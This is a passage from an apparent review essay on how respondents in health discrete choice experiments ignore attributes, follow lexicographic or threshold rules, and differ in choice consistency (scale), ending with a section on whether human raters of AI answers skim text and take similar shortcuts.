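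Conlon (2025), in *Inattention, Information Provision, and (Failures of) Revealed Preference*, showed experimentally that inattention can distort choices. He set the value of each attribute himself, so any difference between that value and participants' reactions was a mistake. Participants reacted much more to some attributes than to others. Telling them the value of a desirable attribute made them pay far more attention to it, even when they already knew the value. A health survey has no such known values to compare with, and an attribute that seems unimportant there might matter to the same people after a one-line reminder.

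## What can be concluded when a respondent always follows one attribute?

Some respondents seem to decide every choice by one attribute. A woman who always picks the treatment with longer survival may be following a rule that puts survival first, regardless of the other attributes. She may instead weigh everything and find that nothing in the survey is worth a shorter life, or she may have read only the survival attribute. Her choices show only that survival outweighed the other attributes at the levels the survey used. To learn more, health economists have counted such respondents, listened to them as they chose, and fitted models of the rules they might follow.

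### Trading one attribute for another

Economists call a choice compensatory if a large enough gain on one attribute can make up for a loss on another. The weighted sum in a logit model is compensatory as long as no weight is zero. Lexicographic choice is not. If a respondent puts survival first, for example, no reduction in pain can make up for losing a day of it. Hensher (2012), in *Attribute Processing as a Behavioural Strategy in Choice Making*, points out that ignoring an attribute is also non-compensatory, since improving an ignored attribute cannot make up for a loss on another.

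Lexicographic choice also violates the continuity axiom, which requires that someone who prefers A to B still prefer A after a small enough change to either option. Suppose two treatments both offer 24 months of survival and A causes less pain. A lexicographic respondent who puts survival first prefers A, but she would switch to B if it offered any extra survival, however little.

Goswami, Mitra and Sen (2021), in *A characterization of lexicographic preferences*, note that textbooks often use lexicographic preference as their example of discontinuity. No set of scores can reproduce such a preference if two or more attributes vary continuously. But Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, observes that any transitive preference over a finite number of options has a matching set of scores. A survey with three levels per attribute never contains the tiny differences that would expose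 a discontinuity, and neither do many real choices. Goswami and colleagues give the example of two Samsung phones, one at $479.99 with 64 GB of storage and the other at $599.99 with 128 GB. A buyer who decides on price alone will still choose the first phone if the second becomes slightly cheaper.

Goswami and colleagues also separate lexicographic preference from dominant preference, in which a person cares about only one attribute. Her utility is the level of that attribute, so her preferences satisfy continuity. The two respondents behave differently only when the options tie on the top attribute. The lexicographic respondent then chooses by the next attribute, while the one with a dominant preference is indifferent.

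### Thresholds and cycles

Switching treatments for one extra minute of life looks absurd. Tversky studied a more plausible rule, the lexicographic semiorder, in which a person follows the most important attribute only if the options differ on it by more than some threshold. Otherwise, she treats them as equal on that attribute and moves on to the next. His example is an employer who cares most about intelligence but disregards differences of up to three IQ points because she knows that test scores are unreliable.

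This sensible rule can produce a cycle. Suppose three applicants have IQs of 120, 123 and 126, and six, four and two years of experience. The employer prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, because in each pair the preferred applicant has more experience. But the first and third differ by six IQ points, so he prefers the third to the first. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences, even though the employer applies one rule without error.

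Tversky tested whether people choose this way with five gambles. The chance of winning rose in small steps from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. He showed the chances as sectors of a disc instead of numbers so that small differences would be easy to disregard. From 18 Harvard students, he selected eight who in a first session had mostly chosen the bigger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles but the better chance when comparing the two extremes. These eight made every comparison 20 times over five weeks. One student preferred each gamble to the next in 75% to 85% of comparisons, yet chose the first over the last only 15% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, the four preferences between neighbouring gambles would have implied choosing the first over the last 99.7% of the time. By Tversky's test, five of the eight students violated transitivity. When he explained transitivity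 to them afterwards, they were almost certain that their preferences satisfied it.

Later researchers have disputed how strong this evidence is. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) recounts that a 1985 reanalysis found an error in Tversky's test and only one clear violation among the eight students. With more accurate methods, the number is three. In four later experiments with the same gambles, the choices of somewhat more than 20% of participants gave strong evidence against transitivity.

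Someone who trades one attribute off against the other can also produce a cycle. The employer might weigh both attributes but give large differences more than proportional importance. Suppose a gap of three IQ points counts for 1 and a gap of six for 4, while two years of experience count for 1.5 and four years for 3. He then produces the same cycle, even though he considers both attributes in every comparison. Ranyard and colleagues fitted a compensatory model of this kind and a threshold model to Tversky's data and the four later experiments. The compensatory model fitted significantly better for about a fifth of all participants.

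Birnbaum (2010) tested more directly whether people combine attributes when they choose between gambles. He looked for two changes that were each too small to reverse a preference but reversed it together. Someone who examines one attribute at a time and stops at the first decisive difference should never show this pattern. Most people showed it, and very few showed the cycles that a well-known threshold rule predicts.

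Thresholds may still explain some of the non-attendance in surveys. Hensher compared 16 survey designs and found that respondents reported ignoring more attributes when the levels were close together. Conversely, someone with a threshold looks strictly lexicographic in any survey whose levels all differ by more than that threshold.

### Elimination by aspects

Lexicographic respondents go through the attributes in a fixed order. In elimination by aspects, a theory that Tversky published in 1972, the order varies from one choice to the next. An aspect is a feature that an option either has or lacks. The person draws an aspect at random, with a higher chance for aspects that matter more to her, and discards every option without it. She repeats this until one option is left. The lecture slides *Heuristic Choice Models* give the formula for two options,

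$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{v(A\setminus B)}{v(A\setminus B)+v(B\setminus A)},$$

where $v(A\setminus B)$ is the total weight of the aspects that A has and B lacks. Aspects that both options share cannot eliminate either of them, so they drop out.

If a cure has a weight of 8 and convenience and low cost have weights of 1 each, a respondent choosing between a treatment that only cures and one that is only convenient and cheap will pick the cure 80% of the time. In the other 20%, she starts with convenience or cost and picks the other treatment. She follows one attribute in every choice, but not the same one throughout a survey, so a search for respondents who always follow one attribute will usually miss her.

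When options have no aspects in common, the formula is Bradley-Terry with $v=e^r$. Kohli and Jedidi (2015), in *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects*, derive the whole theory from random utilities attached to aspects instead of options, and obtain the logit model as a special case. The two models differ when options overlap. In an example from the slides, trips to Paris and Rome each have a weight of 1,000, and a dollar has a weight of 1. Paris and Rome each win half the time against each other. Paris with a dollar always beats plain Paris, because the dollar is the only difference, but it beats Rome only 1,001 times in 2,001. This is impossible under Bradley-Terry, because Paris and Rome would have equal scores and would therefore do equally well against any third option.

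### Counting dominant preferences

Health economists have mostly looked for respondents who follow the same attribute throughout. Scott (2002), in *Identifying and analysing dominant preferences in discrete choice experiments*, focused on this pattern in health care, and later studies use his term "dominant preferences". Goswami and colleagues cite his article as one in which dominant and lexicographic preferences are hard to tell apart.

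Researchers usually look for a pattern in each person's choices. *Quantifying Benefit-Risk Trade-Offs Toward Prophylactic Treatment Among Adult Patients With Hemophilia A*, a Chinese study, checked whether a patient had picked the option with the better level of a given attribute in all seven tasks. *Adverse perception of cough in patients with severe asthma* counted patients who always chose the option with the mildest level of a given symptom. It left out two tasks in which one option was better on every symptom, since those tasks required no trade-off. For each symptom, it also left out the tasks in which both options had the same level. Leaving out these ties is reasonable when counting dominance, but they could show whether a patient then turns to the next symptom, as a lexicographic respondent would.

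Leaving out tasks also makes it easier to pass the test by luck. Someone who guesses has a 1 in 128 chance of matching a particular attribute in all seven tasks, so with five attributes up to 4% of guessers would seem to have a dominant preference. With only four tasks per attribute, the figure could reach 31%. The test also misses respondents who follow one attribute but slip once. A lexicographic respondent who misclicks in 5% of tasks has only a 70% chance of a perfect record over seven.

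Analysts can also fit two models to the whole sample, one with all the attributes and one with a single attribute, and check whether that attribute's coefficient changes. Researchers disagree about how to interpret the result. The haemophilia study treated a notable difference between the coefficients as a sign of dominance. *The choice and preference for public-private health care among urban residents*, another Chinese study, treated the absence of a significant difference as the sign, and found no dominant attribute by this criterion. The second reading makes more sense, because if everyone follows one attribute, removing the others should change little. But a real difference can also go undetected because the sample is small. And because the test pools respondents, it can miss dominance when different people follow different attributes.

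Health surveys define this behavior too differently for an average rate to be meaningful. Survey designers also try to keep the rate down. Mühlbacher, Kaczynski and colleagues (2016), in *Experimental measurement of preferences in health and healthcare using best-worst scaling*, advise researchers not to include attributes that respondents would refuse to trade. A low rate in a well-designed survey may therefore reflect the choice of attributes more than how people usually decide.

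### Steep weights look the same

A respondent who always follows one attribute may still be weighing the others, so her choices are little evidence of which rule she uses. Suppose treatments have three yes-or-no attributes: whether they cure the illness, come as a tablet, and avoid hospital visits. A respondent scores each treatment by adding 5 points for a cure and 1 point for each of the other two attributes. If only one of two treatments cures the illness, it gets 5 points for that, and the other treatment can score at most 2. Without noise, she always picks the cure, just as a lexicographic respondent who ranks cure first would.

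A respondent who adds up weights makes the same choices as a lexicographic respondent if each weight is larger than the sum of all the weights below it. With weights of 5, 1 and 1, she is indifferent between a tablet and avoiding hospital when both treatments cure or neither does, whereas a lexicographic respondent always prefers one of them. With weights of 5, 2 and 1, she has that preference too. The two respondents then agree on every possible pair of treatments, so even unlimited noiseless data from this survey could not distinguish them.

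Logit noise gives only limited help in distinguishing a respondent who trades between attributes from one who is strictly lexicographic. When the cure favors one option and both other attributes favor the alternative, the respondent with weights of 5, 1 and 1 prefers the cure option by 3 points and picks it about 95% of the time. The probability that she picks it in all eight such tasks is $0.953^8$, or about 68%, even though these are the tasks most likely to reveal that she trades. If only one attribute opposes the cure, that probability rises to 86%. Suppose one respondent in ten is strictly lexicographic and the rest have these weights. Of those who choose the cure in all eight of the harder tasks, only 14% are lexicographic.

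Differences of this size occur in real surveys. *Prioritising health service innovation investments using public preferences* reports an ordinary logit model in which an innovation for people with cancer scored 1.56 and one for people with drug addiction scored −1.57. If the two are otherwise identical, the model predicts that 96% of respondents will choose the one for cancer. The model also gives cost a negative weight, so the choice would reverse if the innovation for cancer were expensive enough relative to the other.

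A perfect record of following one attribute gives a lower bound on the respondent's trade-off rate. If she repeatedly gives up both a tablet and freedom from hospital visits for a cure, the cure is probably worth more to her than both together, but her choices don't show how much more. To narrow this down, the researcher has to offer more in exchange, such as a payment that rises until she switches, or reduce the advantage on the top attribute from a cure to a slight improvement. If she switches, she is not lexicographic, because a lexicographic respondent would follow the top attribute in every such task. If she never switches, the lower bound rises, but a larger offer might still have changed her mind.

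### What respondents say while choosing

Ryan, Watson and Entwistle (2009), in *Rationalising the 'irrational'*, asked people to think aloud during a survey about bowel cancer screening, and compared their comments with the assumptions of utility theory, including continuity. They concluded that respondents who appeared not to make trade-offs valued an attribute very highly, as in the case of steep weights, and were not trying to simplify the task. Some respondents also assumed that a more expensive test was a better one, so a person who seemed to follow cost could have been choosing by quality.

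A respondent may also develop a rule during the survey. Healthcare Economist's blog post *Think aloud a tool for experimental economists* (2009) quotes an unemployed study participant who at first thought £48 was more than they could afford. As the questions continued, the participant said, "the cost was coming out of the equation".

Yiu, Al-Janabi and colleagues (2022), in *The use of composite time trade-off and discrete choice experiment methods*, listened to 14 people in Britain, mostly recruited among university staff and students. Each made eight choices between two states of mental well-being, described by seven items such as feeling relaxed and feeling close to other people. Six participants based their choices only on the most important item or items. Yiu and colleagues call this lexicographic ordering and a violation of continuity, which goes further than the evidence. One of the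 six explained a choice by saying that in option B you are relaxed and have people close to you. Someone who trades those two items against each other and ignores the other five satisfies continuity.

The same interviews revealed other shortcuts. Four participants counted how often each level occurred and chose the option with the higher total, which amounts to giving every item the same weight. Nine preferred options without extreme levels, so an item's importance to them depended on the levels of the other items. A weighted sum can describe that preference only if the researcher adds terms for combinations of items.

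Other think-aloud studies found more trading. *A think aloud study comparing the validity and acceptability* reports clear evidence of it among 24 adults choosing between health care priorities. Veldwijk (2016) found that participants used complex decision strategies, as we would expect under continuity. Because the samples are small, these interviews are better evidence of how people choose than of how common each strategy is. Still, they make it doubtful that everyone who always follows one attribute refuses to trade, which weakens the case for deleting these respondents' answers, as some health economists do.

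### Models of the rule itself

An analyst can add the suspected rules to a latent class model instead of deleting respondents. For a class that eliminates by a feature, the model removes every option with that feature and applies the logit formula to the rest. For a class that selects by a feature, it keeps only the options that have it. If a task has two options and exactly one remains, the model predicts that class's choice with certainty, so a single contrary choice shows that a respondent does not belong to that class.

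Erdem, Campbell and Thompson (2014), in *Elimination and selection by aspects in health choice experiments*, allowed for both kinds of rule in a survey of the public's preferences for health service innovations. This substantially improved the model's fit and changed the estimates of willingness to pay. They also allowed for differences in taste. Otherwise, analysts might mistake a strong preference for an elimination rule, just as they can mistake a weak one for non-attendance. Even so, the better fit shows that the rules describe the choices well, but people with sufficiently steep weights would have made nearly the same choices.

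Another approach uses a model flexible enough to learn whatever rule a person follows. *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making* (Cao, Nock and Davis, 2026) simulated people who chose by five known rules, including Tversky's threshold rule, and trained four kinds of model to predict their choices. The more flexible models, such as a neural network, generally predicted better than a logit. However, accurate predictions do not show which rule a person follows. The models also learned from as many as 300 choices per simulated person, while respondents in the health surveys described so far made between four and twelve.

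The simulation also shows that a simple count can easily miss a real rule. Attribute levels ranged from 0 to 1 and the threshold was 0.2, so the top attribute decides 64% of choices. In half of the rest, the respondent happens to pick the option that is better on that attribute. The respondent therefore appears to follow it 82% of the time, and has only a 20% chance of doing so in all of eight tasks.

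## How much does consistency differ between respondents and between tasks?

Health economists have estimated how much scale differs between respondents and between tasks, and some of the differences are large. In an American survey, a fairly consistent respondent had five to seven times the scale of a fairly inconsistent one. In Dutch and Peruvian surveys, scale also varied between kinds of question. The differences between tasks are easier to trust because researchers know which task each choice came from. They usually have to infer differences between people from the choices, and can easily mistake a strong preference for a consistent one.

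### Identical values, different coefficients

Suppose Anna and Ben both value an extra year of life at 1 point and avoiding severe pain at 2 points, so each would give up two years to avoid the pain. Anna's scale is 1 and Ben's is 0.4. A logit coefficient is scale times weight, so Anna's coefficients are 1 and 2, while Ben's are 0.4 and 0.8. When choosing between a painless treatment and one that adds a year of life but causes severe pain, Anna picks the painless one 73% of the time and Ben 60%.

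An analyst who compares the coefficients for pain might conclude that Ben minds pain less than half as much as Anna does, but the same comparison would suggest that he also cares less than half as much about staying alive. Comparing trade-off rates avoids this mistake, because both would give up two years of life to avoid the pain.

Comparisons between groups have the same problem. In *Estimating preferences for a dermatology consultation using Best-Worst Scaling*, patients picked the best and worst feature of each of 16 appointments. The gap in value between good and bad levels was wider among more educated patients for all four attributes, significantly so for two. The paper suggests that these patients see greater differences between appointments because they have better access to private care. Less noisy answers would also widen every gap, but they should have widened the differences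 between the attributes' average values too, and those differences did not change detectably. The study had only 55 patients, too few to tell which explanation is right.

Davis, Burton and Kragt use two choice experiments in *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis* to show that reported coefficients vary with arbitrary decisions about how to fix the scale. They also give examples of published papers that have this problem.

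Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere proposed a test in 1993 for whether two groups differ in their relative weights or only in scale. The analyst first fits a separate logit model to each group and notes the log-likelihoods, $L_1$ and $L_2$. Next, the analyst fits one model to both groups, with the same weights for everyone but a free scale factor for the second group, and obtains $L_\lambda$. One way to do this is to multiply all the attribute levels in the second group's data by a trial value of the factor, fit an ordinary logit to the combined data, and repeat until the fit is as good as possible. The statistic

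$$-2\big[L_\lambda-(L_1+L_2)\big]$$

measures how much worse the data fit when the groups must share relative weights. With $K$ attributes, the separate models have $2K$ coefficients and the joint model has $K+1$ parameters, so the analyst compares the statistic with a chi-squared distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom. If it is too large, the groups have different tastes and the test ends there, since no common set of weights remains against which to compare their scales. Otherwise, the analyst fits the joint model again with equal scales, obtains $L_0$, and compares $-2(L_0-L_\lambda)$ with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom.

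Suppose a survey has five attributes, the separate models for the two groups have log-likelihoods of −1,000 and −1,200, and the joint model with a free scale factor has −2,203. The first statistic is 6, below the 5% threshold of 9.5, so the groups may well share the same relative weights. If requiring equal scales lowers the joint log-likelihood to −2,215, the second statistic is 24, far above its threshold of 3.8, and the analyst concludes that one group is noisier. In a small sample, though, the first test can easily miss a real difference in tastes, and the analyst will then attribute that difference to scale.

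### Scale that depends on the task

The heteroskedastic logit extends this idea from two groups to any recorded feature of a person or task. For person $n$ in task $t$, the model is

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(\lambda_{nt}(V_A-V_B)\big),\qquad \lambda_{nt}=\exp(\delta' z_{nt}),$$

where $V$ is the weighted sum of an option's attributes, $z_{nt}$ lists features such as the task's position in the survey, and $\delta$ holds their effects. The exponential keeps the scale positive. If long questions have an effect of −0.7, for example, the scale on long questions is half that on short ones.

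Researchers have fitted such models to surveys about the EQ-5D-5L, a standard questionnaire that describes health by five attributes: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Each attribute has five levels, from no problems to extreme problems, so there are 3,125 possible health states. Economists need a value for each state to compare treatments for different illnesses, and can estimate these values from choices between states.

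Karim, Craig and Groothuis-Oudshoorn (2022), in *Exploring the importance of controlling heteroskedasticity and heterogeneity in health valuation*, analysed the answers of 380 Dutch adults. For each of 25 health states, participants picked the best and worst feature and chose between that state and a fixed one of middling severity. Scale rose until about the fourteenth task and then fell, as one would expect if people learn a task and then tire of it. According to the published coefficients, the peak was about 27% above the starting level. Scale varied more between kinds of task, and was only 37% as large when people compared two states as when they picked the worst feature of one.

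These differences hardly affected the health values. Across the 3,125 states, values from the heteroskedastic model had a correlation of 0.995 with those from an ordinary logit. The study set the best state to 1 and the worst to 0, so a change in overall scale could not have appeared in these values.

The values changed more in a Peruvian survey. *Preference heterogeneity in health valuation* (Karim, Craig and colleagues, 2023) used data from 983 people who made 34 choices each. Ten choices were between health states alone, and the other 24 also described how long the person would live. Including lifespan let the researchers express values in quality-adjusted life years, where a year in full health counts as 1, dying immediately counts as 0, and a state worse than death is negative. Scale was lower in the choices that involved lifespan. When the model allowed for this difference and for response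 times, the value of a year in the worst state rose from −0.82 to −0.66, based on sums of the published coefficients.

The likely reason is that choices between health states alone show how bad one problem is relative to another, while choices that involve lifespan show how bad the problems are relative to losing years of life. Because the first kind of choice is more consistent, a model with a single scale overestimates how bad people think health problems are. Uneven noise can therefore bias a trade-off rate when the noisier tasks also provide most of the information about one side of the trade-off.

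The Peruvian data also show that quick answers aren't always careless. For choices between health states alone, scale was highest when answers took 15 to 29 seconds and lower when they were quicker or slower. But for choices that involved lifespan, answers given in under 15 seconds were more consistent than those that took 30 to 59 seconds. People probably answer faster when one option is clearly better, so a short response time can mean the question was easy.

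### Scale that depends on the person

A heteroskedastic logit captures only differences that go with something the researcher recorded. For other differences between people, health economists mostly use the mixed logit. If people's coefficients $\theta$ follow a distribution $f$ and each task has two options, the probability of person $n$'s whole series of choices is

$$P_n=\int \prod_{t=1}^{T}\sigma\big(\theta'\Delta x_{nt}\big)\,f(\theta)\,d\theta,$$

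where $\Delta x_{nt}$ is the chosen option's attributes minus the rejected option's. The integral usually has no exact solution, so a program draws many values of $\theta$ from the distribution and averages the results. It then fits the distribution's means, spreads and correlations to the observed choices.

If people differ only in scale, the sizes of all their coefficients rise and fall together, so the coefficients are correlated. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, point out that a mixed logit with freely correlated coefficients therefore allows for differences in scale. A model that assumes uncorrelated coefficients does not, and it is likely to exaggerate how much people's tastes differ.

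The scale-adjusted latent class model adds a second set of classes to the latent class model. Each person belongs to one of $M$ taste classes, with weights $\beta_m$, and also to one of $S$ scale classes, with scale $\lambda_s$:

$$P_n=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\pi_m\sum_{s=1}^{S}\rho_s\prod_{t=1}^{T}\sigma\big(\lambda_s\,\beta_m'\Delta x_{nt}\big).$$

Here $\pi_m$ and $\rho_s$ are the shares of people in each class. Three taste classes and two scale classes make six kinds of people. In both EQ-5D-5L studies, the shares also depended on people's characteristics, and scale could vary between tasks within each class.

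In the Dutch study, Karim and colleagues found two taste classes. Members of one class, 29% of the sample and disproportionately young men, would choose the best possible health over the worst only 55% of the time, compared with 99.8% in the other class. The researchers call the less consistent class a "garbage class", but it could equally count as a scale class with a scale near zero.

The model also placed 59% of respondents in the noisier of two scale classes. Some outside evidence suggests that this class captures carelessness. In one comparison, which the researchers left out of the estimation, one state was clearly better than the other. The 72 of 380 respondents who got it wrong had about three times the odds of belonging to the noisier class. The effect on the health values was again small. The model's 20 coefficients had a correlation of 0.73 with those of the official Dutch values,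 compared with 0.69 for an ordinary logit and 0.63 for the heteroskedastic one, but the confidence intervals overlap widely.

Karim and colleagues found that respondents in Peru differed widely in taste. A third cared most about quality of life and valued a year in the worst health state at −2.11. Another 27% cared most about length of life and valued the same year at 0.36, which means they would rather live through it than die. The remaining 40% were in between, at −0.38. These values are trade-offs between health and time, so differences in scale alone would not produce them. The average over the three classes is about −0.76, between the −0.82 and −0.66 of the two simpler models, so the three-class model was mainly useful for showing how much people disagree.

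The researchers also randomly selected some respondents to answer 11 questions of another kind before making the choices. These respondents were considerably more likely to be in the class that cared most about quality of life. A seemingly stable difference in taste can therefore depend partly on what people did a few minutes earlier.

### Letting scale vary continuously

Scale can also have a continuous distribution of its own. The best-known model of this kind is the generalized multinomial logit, which Fiebig and others set out in 2010 in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*. Person $n$'s coefficient for attribute $k$ is

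$$\theta_{nk}=\lambda_n\bar\beta_k+\big[\gamma+(1-\gamma)\lambda_n\big]\eta_{nk},$$

where $\bar\beta_k$ is the average weight, $\eta_{nk}$ is the person's deviation from it, and $\lambda_n$ is the person's scale, which follows a lognormal distribution with a mean of 1. The number $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and controls how far scale also stretches the deviations. At $\gamma=0$ it multiplies the whole coefficient, and at $\gamma=1$ only the average. If everyone has the same scale, the formula reduces to a mixed logit. If nobody deviates from the average weights, only scale differs between people.

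Jumamyradov, Craig and Jakubczyk (2024), in *Scale and rate heterogeneity in the EQ-5D-5L valuation*, used a related model in which people differed in their scale and in how steeply they discounted future years of life, but all had the same weights on health problems. They developed the model on the choices of 1,017 Americans and checked the results on another 1,229. In the first group, the logarithm of scale had a standard deviation of 0.79, so someone one standard deviation above the mean had about five times the scale of someone one standard deviation below it. In the second group, the standard deviation was 1.00 and the ratio was about seven.

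Letting both scale and discounting vary raised the value of a year in the worst state from −0.59 to −0.18 in the first group and from −0.55 to −0.19 in the second. With the second group's values, a treatment that replaces a year in the worst state with a year in full health would gain 1.19 quality-adjusted life years instead of 1.55. In the first group, all 20 health coefficients were statistically significant when both scale and discounting varied. When only scale varied, one more coefficient was insignificant than in the ordinary logit.

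People who discounted the future more also had a larger scale, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.91. Part of this may be an artefact, because steeper discounting shrinks the value of a long life and a larger scale can make up for it. Jumamyradov and colleagues also warn that their estimation method has difficulty estimating correlations.

### Noisy choices or weak preferences?

Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, argue that models with random scale do not measure what their users think they measure. Their argument is easiest to follow when scale and weights are both lognormal. The logarithm of a coefficient is then the logarithm of scale plus the logarithm of the weight. Call the variance of log scale $s$, the variances of the log weights on time and cost $v_1$ and $v_2$, and their covariance $c$. The data can determine only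 the variances and the covariance of the two log coefficients, which are

$$v_1+s,\qquad v_2+s,\qquad c+s.$$

These three quantities can't determine the model's four unknowns, because raising $s$ and lowering the other unknowns by the same amount leaves all three quantities unchanged. Suppose both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.6. The choices would be the same whether people differ in scale ($s=0.6$) and their weights on time and cost are unrelated ($c=0$), or everyone has the same scale ($s=0$) and people who care a lot about time also tend to care a lot about cost ($c=0.6$).

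Hess and Rose analysed 17,020 choices by 2,197 Danes between a faster and a cheaper route, and found that the estimated variation in consistency depended on whether the model allowed the weights to be correlated. With uncorrelated weights, the logarithm of scale had a standard deviation of 1.86, strongly suggesting that respondents differed in consistency. With correlated weights, the standard deviation was 0.12 and indistinguishable from zero. The two models fitted the data almost equally well, as did a third with correlated weights and no separate scale parameter.

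With other distributions, the problem is harder to see. Most users of the generalized multinomial logit assume normal weights and a lognormal scale. Their product can take shapes that a normal distribution cannot, such as a long tail on one side. In the Danish data, adding a random scale to normal weights improved the log-likelihood by about 300 points, but the improvement may reflect only the more flexible shape. Hess and Rose consider this the only correct interpretation, and they note that Fiebig and others had conceded it was possible.

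Assuming that people differ only in scale can also distort estimates of the trade-offs they make. When Hess and Rose added a random scale to an ordinary logit, the log-likelihood improved by 1,121 points, but the estimated value of an hour of travel time fell from 38 kroner to 9. That value is the time coefficient divided by the cost coefficient, so a person's scale cancels out. The large drop therefore suggests that the scale factor had absorbed differences in what people wanted.

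Hess and Train extend the criticism to scale-adjusted latent classes. An ordinary latent class model already allows two classes to have the same relative weights but different scales. Adding scale classes creates more classes, with weights restricted to be proportional within each taste class. The estimated scale captures any tendency of those weights to rise and fall together, whatever the cause.

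Researchers who model scale have replied in several ways. In the Peruvian study, Karim and colleagues argue they separated the two kinds of class by using different variables to predict membership in each. But age, gender and the earlier questions appear in both sets, and none of the variables significantly predicted the scale class, so this gives little reason to think the separation worked. In the Dutch study, Karim and colleagues concede that the adjustment may not fully remove scale from the weights and that their results depend on how they model the two. Jumamyradov and colleagues accept that scale is a form of correlation but consider the point irrelevant to their study, which examined the link between scale and discounting. It does matter for their estimates of how much scale varies, because their model gives everyone the same weights on health problems, so differences in how much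 people mind those problems can appear as differences in scale.

An analyst can at least test whether the coefficients are correlated in the way that differences in scale would produce. A mixed logit with 20 coefficients has 190 free correlations, while the usual generalized multinomial logit replaces them all with one scale parameter. If the simpler model fits about as well, differences in scale are a possible explanation. Hess and Train cite work by Keane and Wasi in which such restrictions were supported in many of ten datasets, though different models performed best on different datasets. Hess and Train consider the conclusion weak, because a dataset may be too small to reveal other correlations.

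Attempts to separate consistency from tastes are more convincing when they use additional information about consistency. Hess and Rose exempt from their criticism models that tie scale to something the researcher observed, and they suggest adding separate measures, such as how engaged respondents were with the survey. The Dutch finding about task order also relies on observed information, and it is hard to see why people's values would change between the first task and the fourteenth. Personal characteristics such as education are less useful because they can affect both tastes and consistency. An analyst who only wants to estimate trade-off rates doesn't need to separate the two and can fit a mixed logit with freely correlated coefficients.

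### What applied studies assume

That model still requires a choice of distribution, and health economists nearly always choose the normal distribution. In *A Break from the Norm?*, Buckell, Wreford and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field's mixed logits and found that 98% of the reported distributions in 2017 and 99% in 2022 were normal. Almost half of the papers did not report the distribution. A normal distribution is symmetrical and has a single peak, so it cannot describe a population in which most people are indifferent to a flavour and a minority hate it. If the analyst also uses it for price, it implies that some people prefer to pay more.

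Buckell and colleagues compared seven distributions on four datasets, including a survey in which 2,031 American smokers and recent quitters chose between cigarettes, e-cigarettes and neither. The estimate of what the average participant would pay to avoid menthol flavour was $5.90 with normal distributions and $12.78 with the most flexible distribution. For e-cigarettes over neither product, the estimates ranged from $6.19 to $13.02. The predicted shares of choices barely changed, and the share for cigarettes was between 47% and 51% in every model. The largest change in predicted shares was in a South African survey about HIV prevention, where the share of women choosing any product ranged from 63% to 71%. As with non-attendance in Ghana, models that make similar predictions can give very different estimates of what people would give up.

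Few applied studies examine scale. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 choice experiments in which patients, clinicians or members of the public chose between AI tools for tasks such as screening and diagnosis. Twenty examined whether preferences differed between people, but only one examined scale. Zhang and colleagues suspect that noise is a particular problem in these surveys, because respondents may struggle to interpret attributes of a technology they can't observe directly. Some of the reported differences in preference could be differences in how well people understood the question. The only model in the review designed to capture scale was a generalized multinomial logit, which cannot separate differences in scale from differences in preference.

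## Do people who compare AI answers take the same shortcuts?

Studies of preference labelling have found that some raters skip parts of answers, reward different features from one another, and reverse their own choices a few days later. The evidence that raters ignore whole attributes or decide by only one is much more indirect. Showing either would require many labels from each person and a good measure of every attribute, and the datasets researchers have studied usually lack one or the other.

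### Unread text

The most detailed record of how raters read comes from de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*. They recruited 300 native English speakers through Prolific, an online research platform, and paid each $3 for a tutorial and ten comparisons. The 1,000 pairs of answers came from a widely used dataset of human preferences about helpfulness, and three people judged each pair. The software blurred all the text except where the participant pointed the mouse, much as Mouselab does in choice experiments. Their dataset, PreferRead, records each person's choice and how long the mouse stayed on each word.

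Participants rarely skipped words at the beginning of an answer but skipped more and more towards the end. On average they skipped 21.7 words of the answer they rejected and 15.6 of the one they chose, out of about 136. De Langis and colleagues suspect that people often recognise the worse answer early and stop reading it. Skipping could also lead people to reject an answer, since someone who gives up halfway never sees what is good about the rest.

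Raters who disagreed with each other had not read noticeably less than those who agreed. The researchers measured word coverage, the share of words on which the mouse rested for at least 160 milliseconds. It averaged 57% among raters who disagreed and 58% among those who agreed, a difference well within chance. Coverage understates reading, because people take in words like "the" without pausing. Raters who disagreed were less likely to have re-read something, but they had gone back and forth between the two answers more often and had read more slowly. As in the Peruvian health survey, slowness probably means that the choice was hard.

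De Langis and colleagues conclude that skimming does not necessarily harm label quality, but agreement is a weak test of quality. If most raters skip the endings, they can miss the same error in the last paragraph and still agree. Agreement was also low overall, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A stronger test would be to place known errors at known positions and check who notices them.

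Even a careful record of which text a rater skipped does not show which attributes the rater ignored. A health survey lists each attribute on its own line, so a respondent who never looks at the price cannot react to it. But the attributes of an AI answer, such as tone and accuracy, are spread throughout the text. A rater can judge the tone from two sentences, or read every word without considering whether it is true.

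Skipping text weakens but does not eliminate a rater's response to an attribute. Suppose one answer in each pair contains an error, equally likely to be anywhere in the text, and a rater who notices it prefers the other answer by 2 points. If she reads the first 70% of every answer, she notices 70% of the errors and picks the error-free answer in 88% of those cases. When she misses the error, she picks the error-free answer half the time. Overall she picks it 77% of the time, so a Bradley-Terry model fitted to her labels would give an error a weight of 1.2 instead of 2. The latent class model for non-attendance has no class for such a rater. Qualities that tend to appear late, such as a caveat or the result of a calculation, lose the most weight.

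Some raters do read closely. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), two people compared each pair of AI-written proofs on five qualities, including conciseness. Their unanimous verdicts sometimes contradicted surface statistics, which the paper treats as direct evidence that they read the proofs instead of counting words. But these raters had to give a separate verdict on each quality, so they were unlikely to overlook any.

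### Which features predict raters' choices

Researchers can also measure features of the answers and check which ones predict the choices. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) did this for seven datasets in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, without fixing the features in advance. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learned a list of 32 ways two answers can differ and described each pair using a few of them. They then used a language model to put each difference into words, such as "uses emojis", and a logistic regression to estimate how much each one changed an answer's chance of winning, after adjusting for length.

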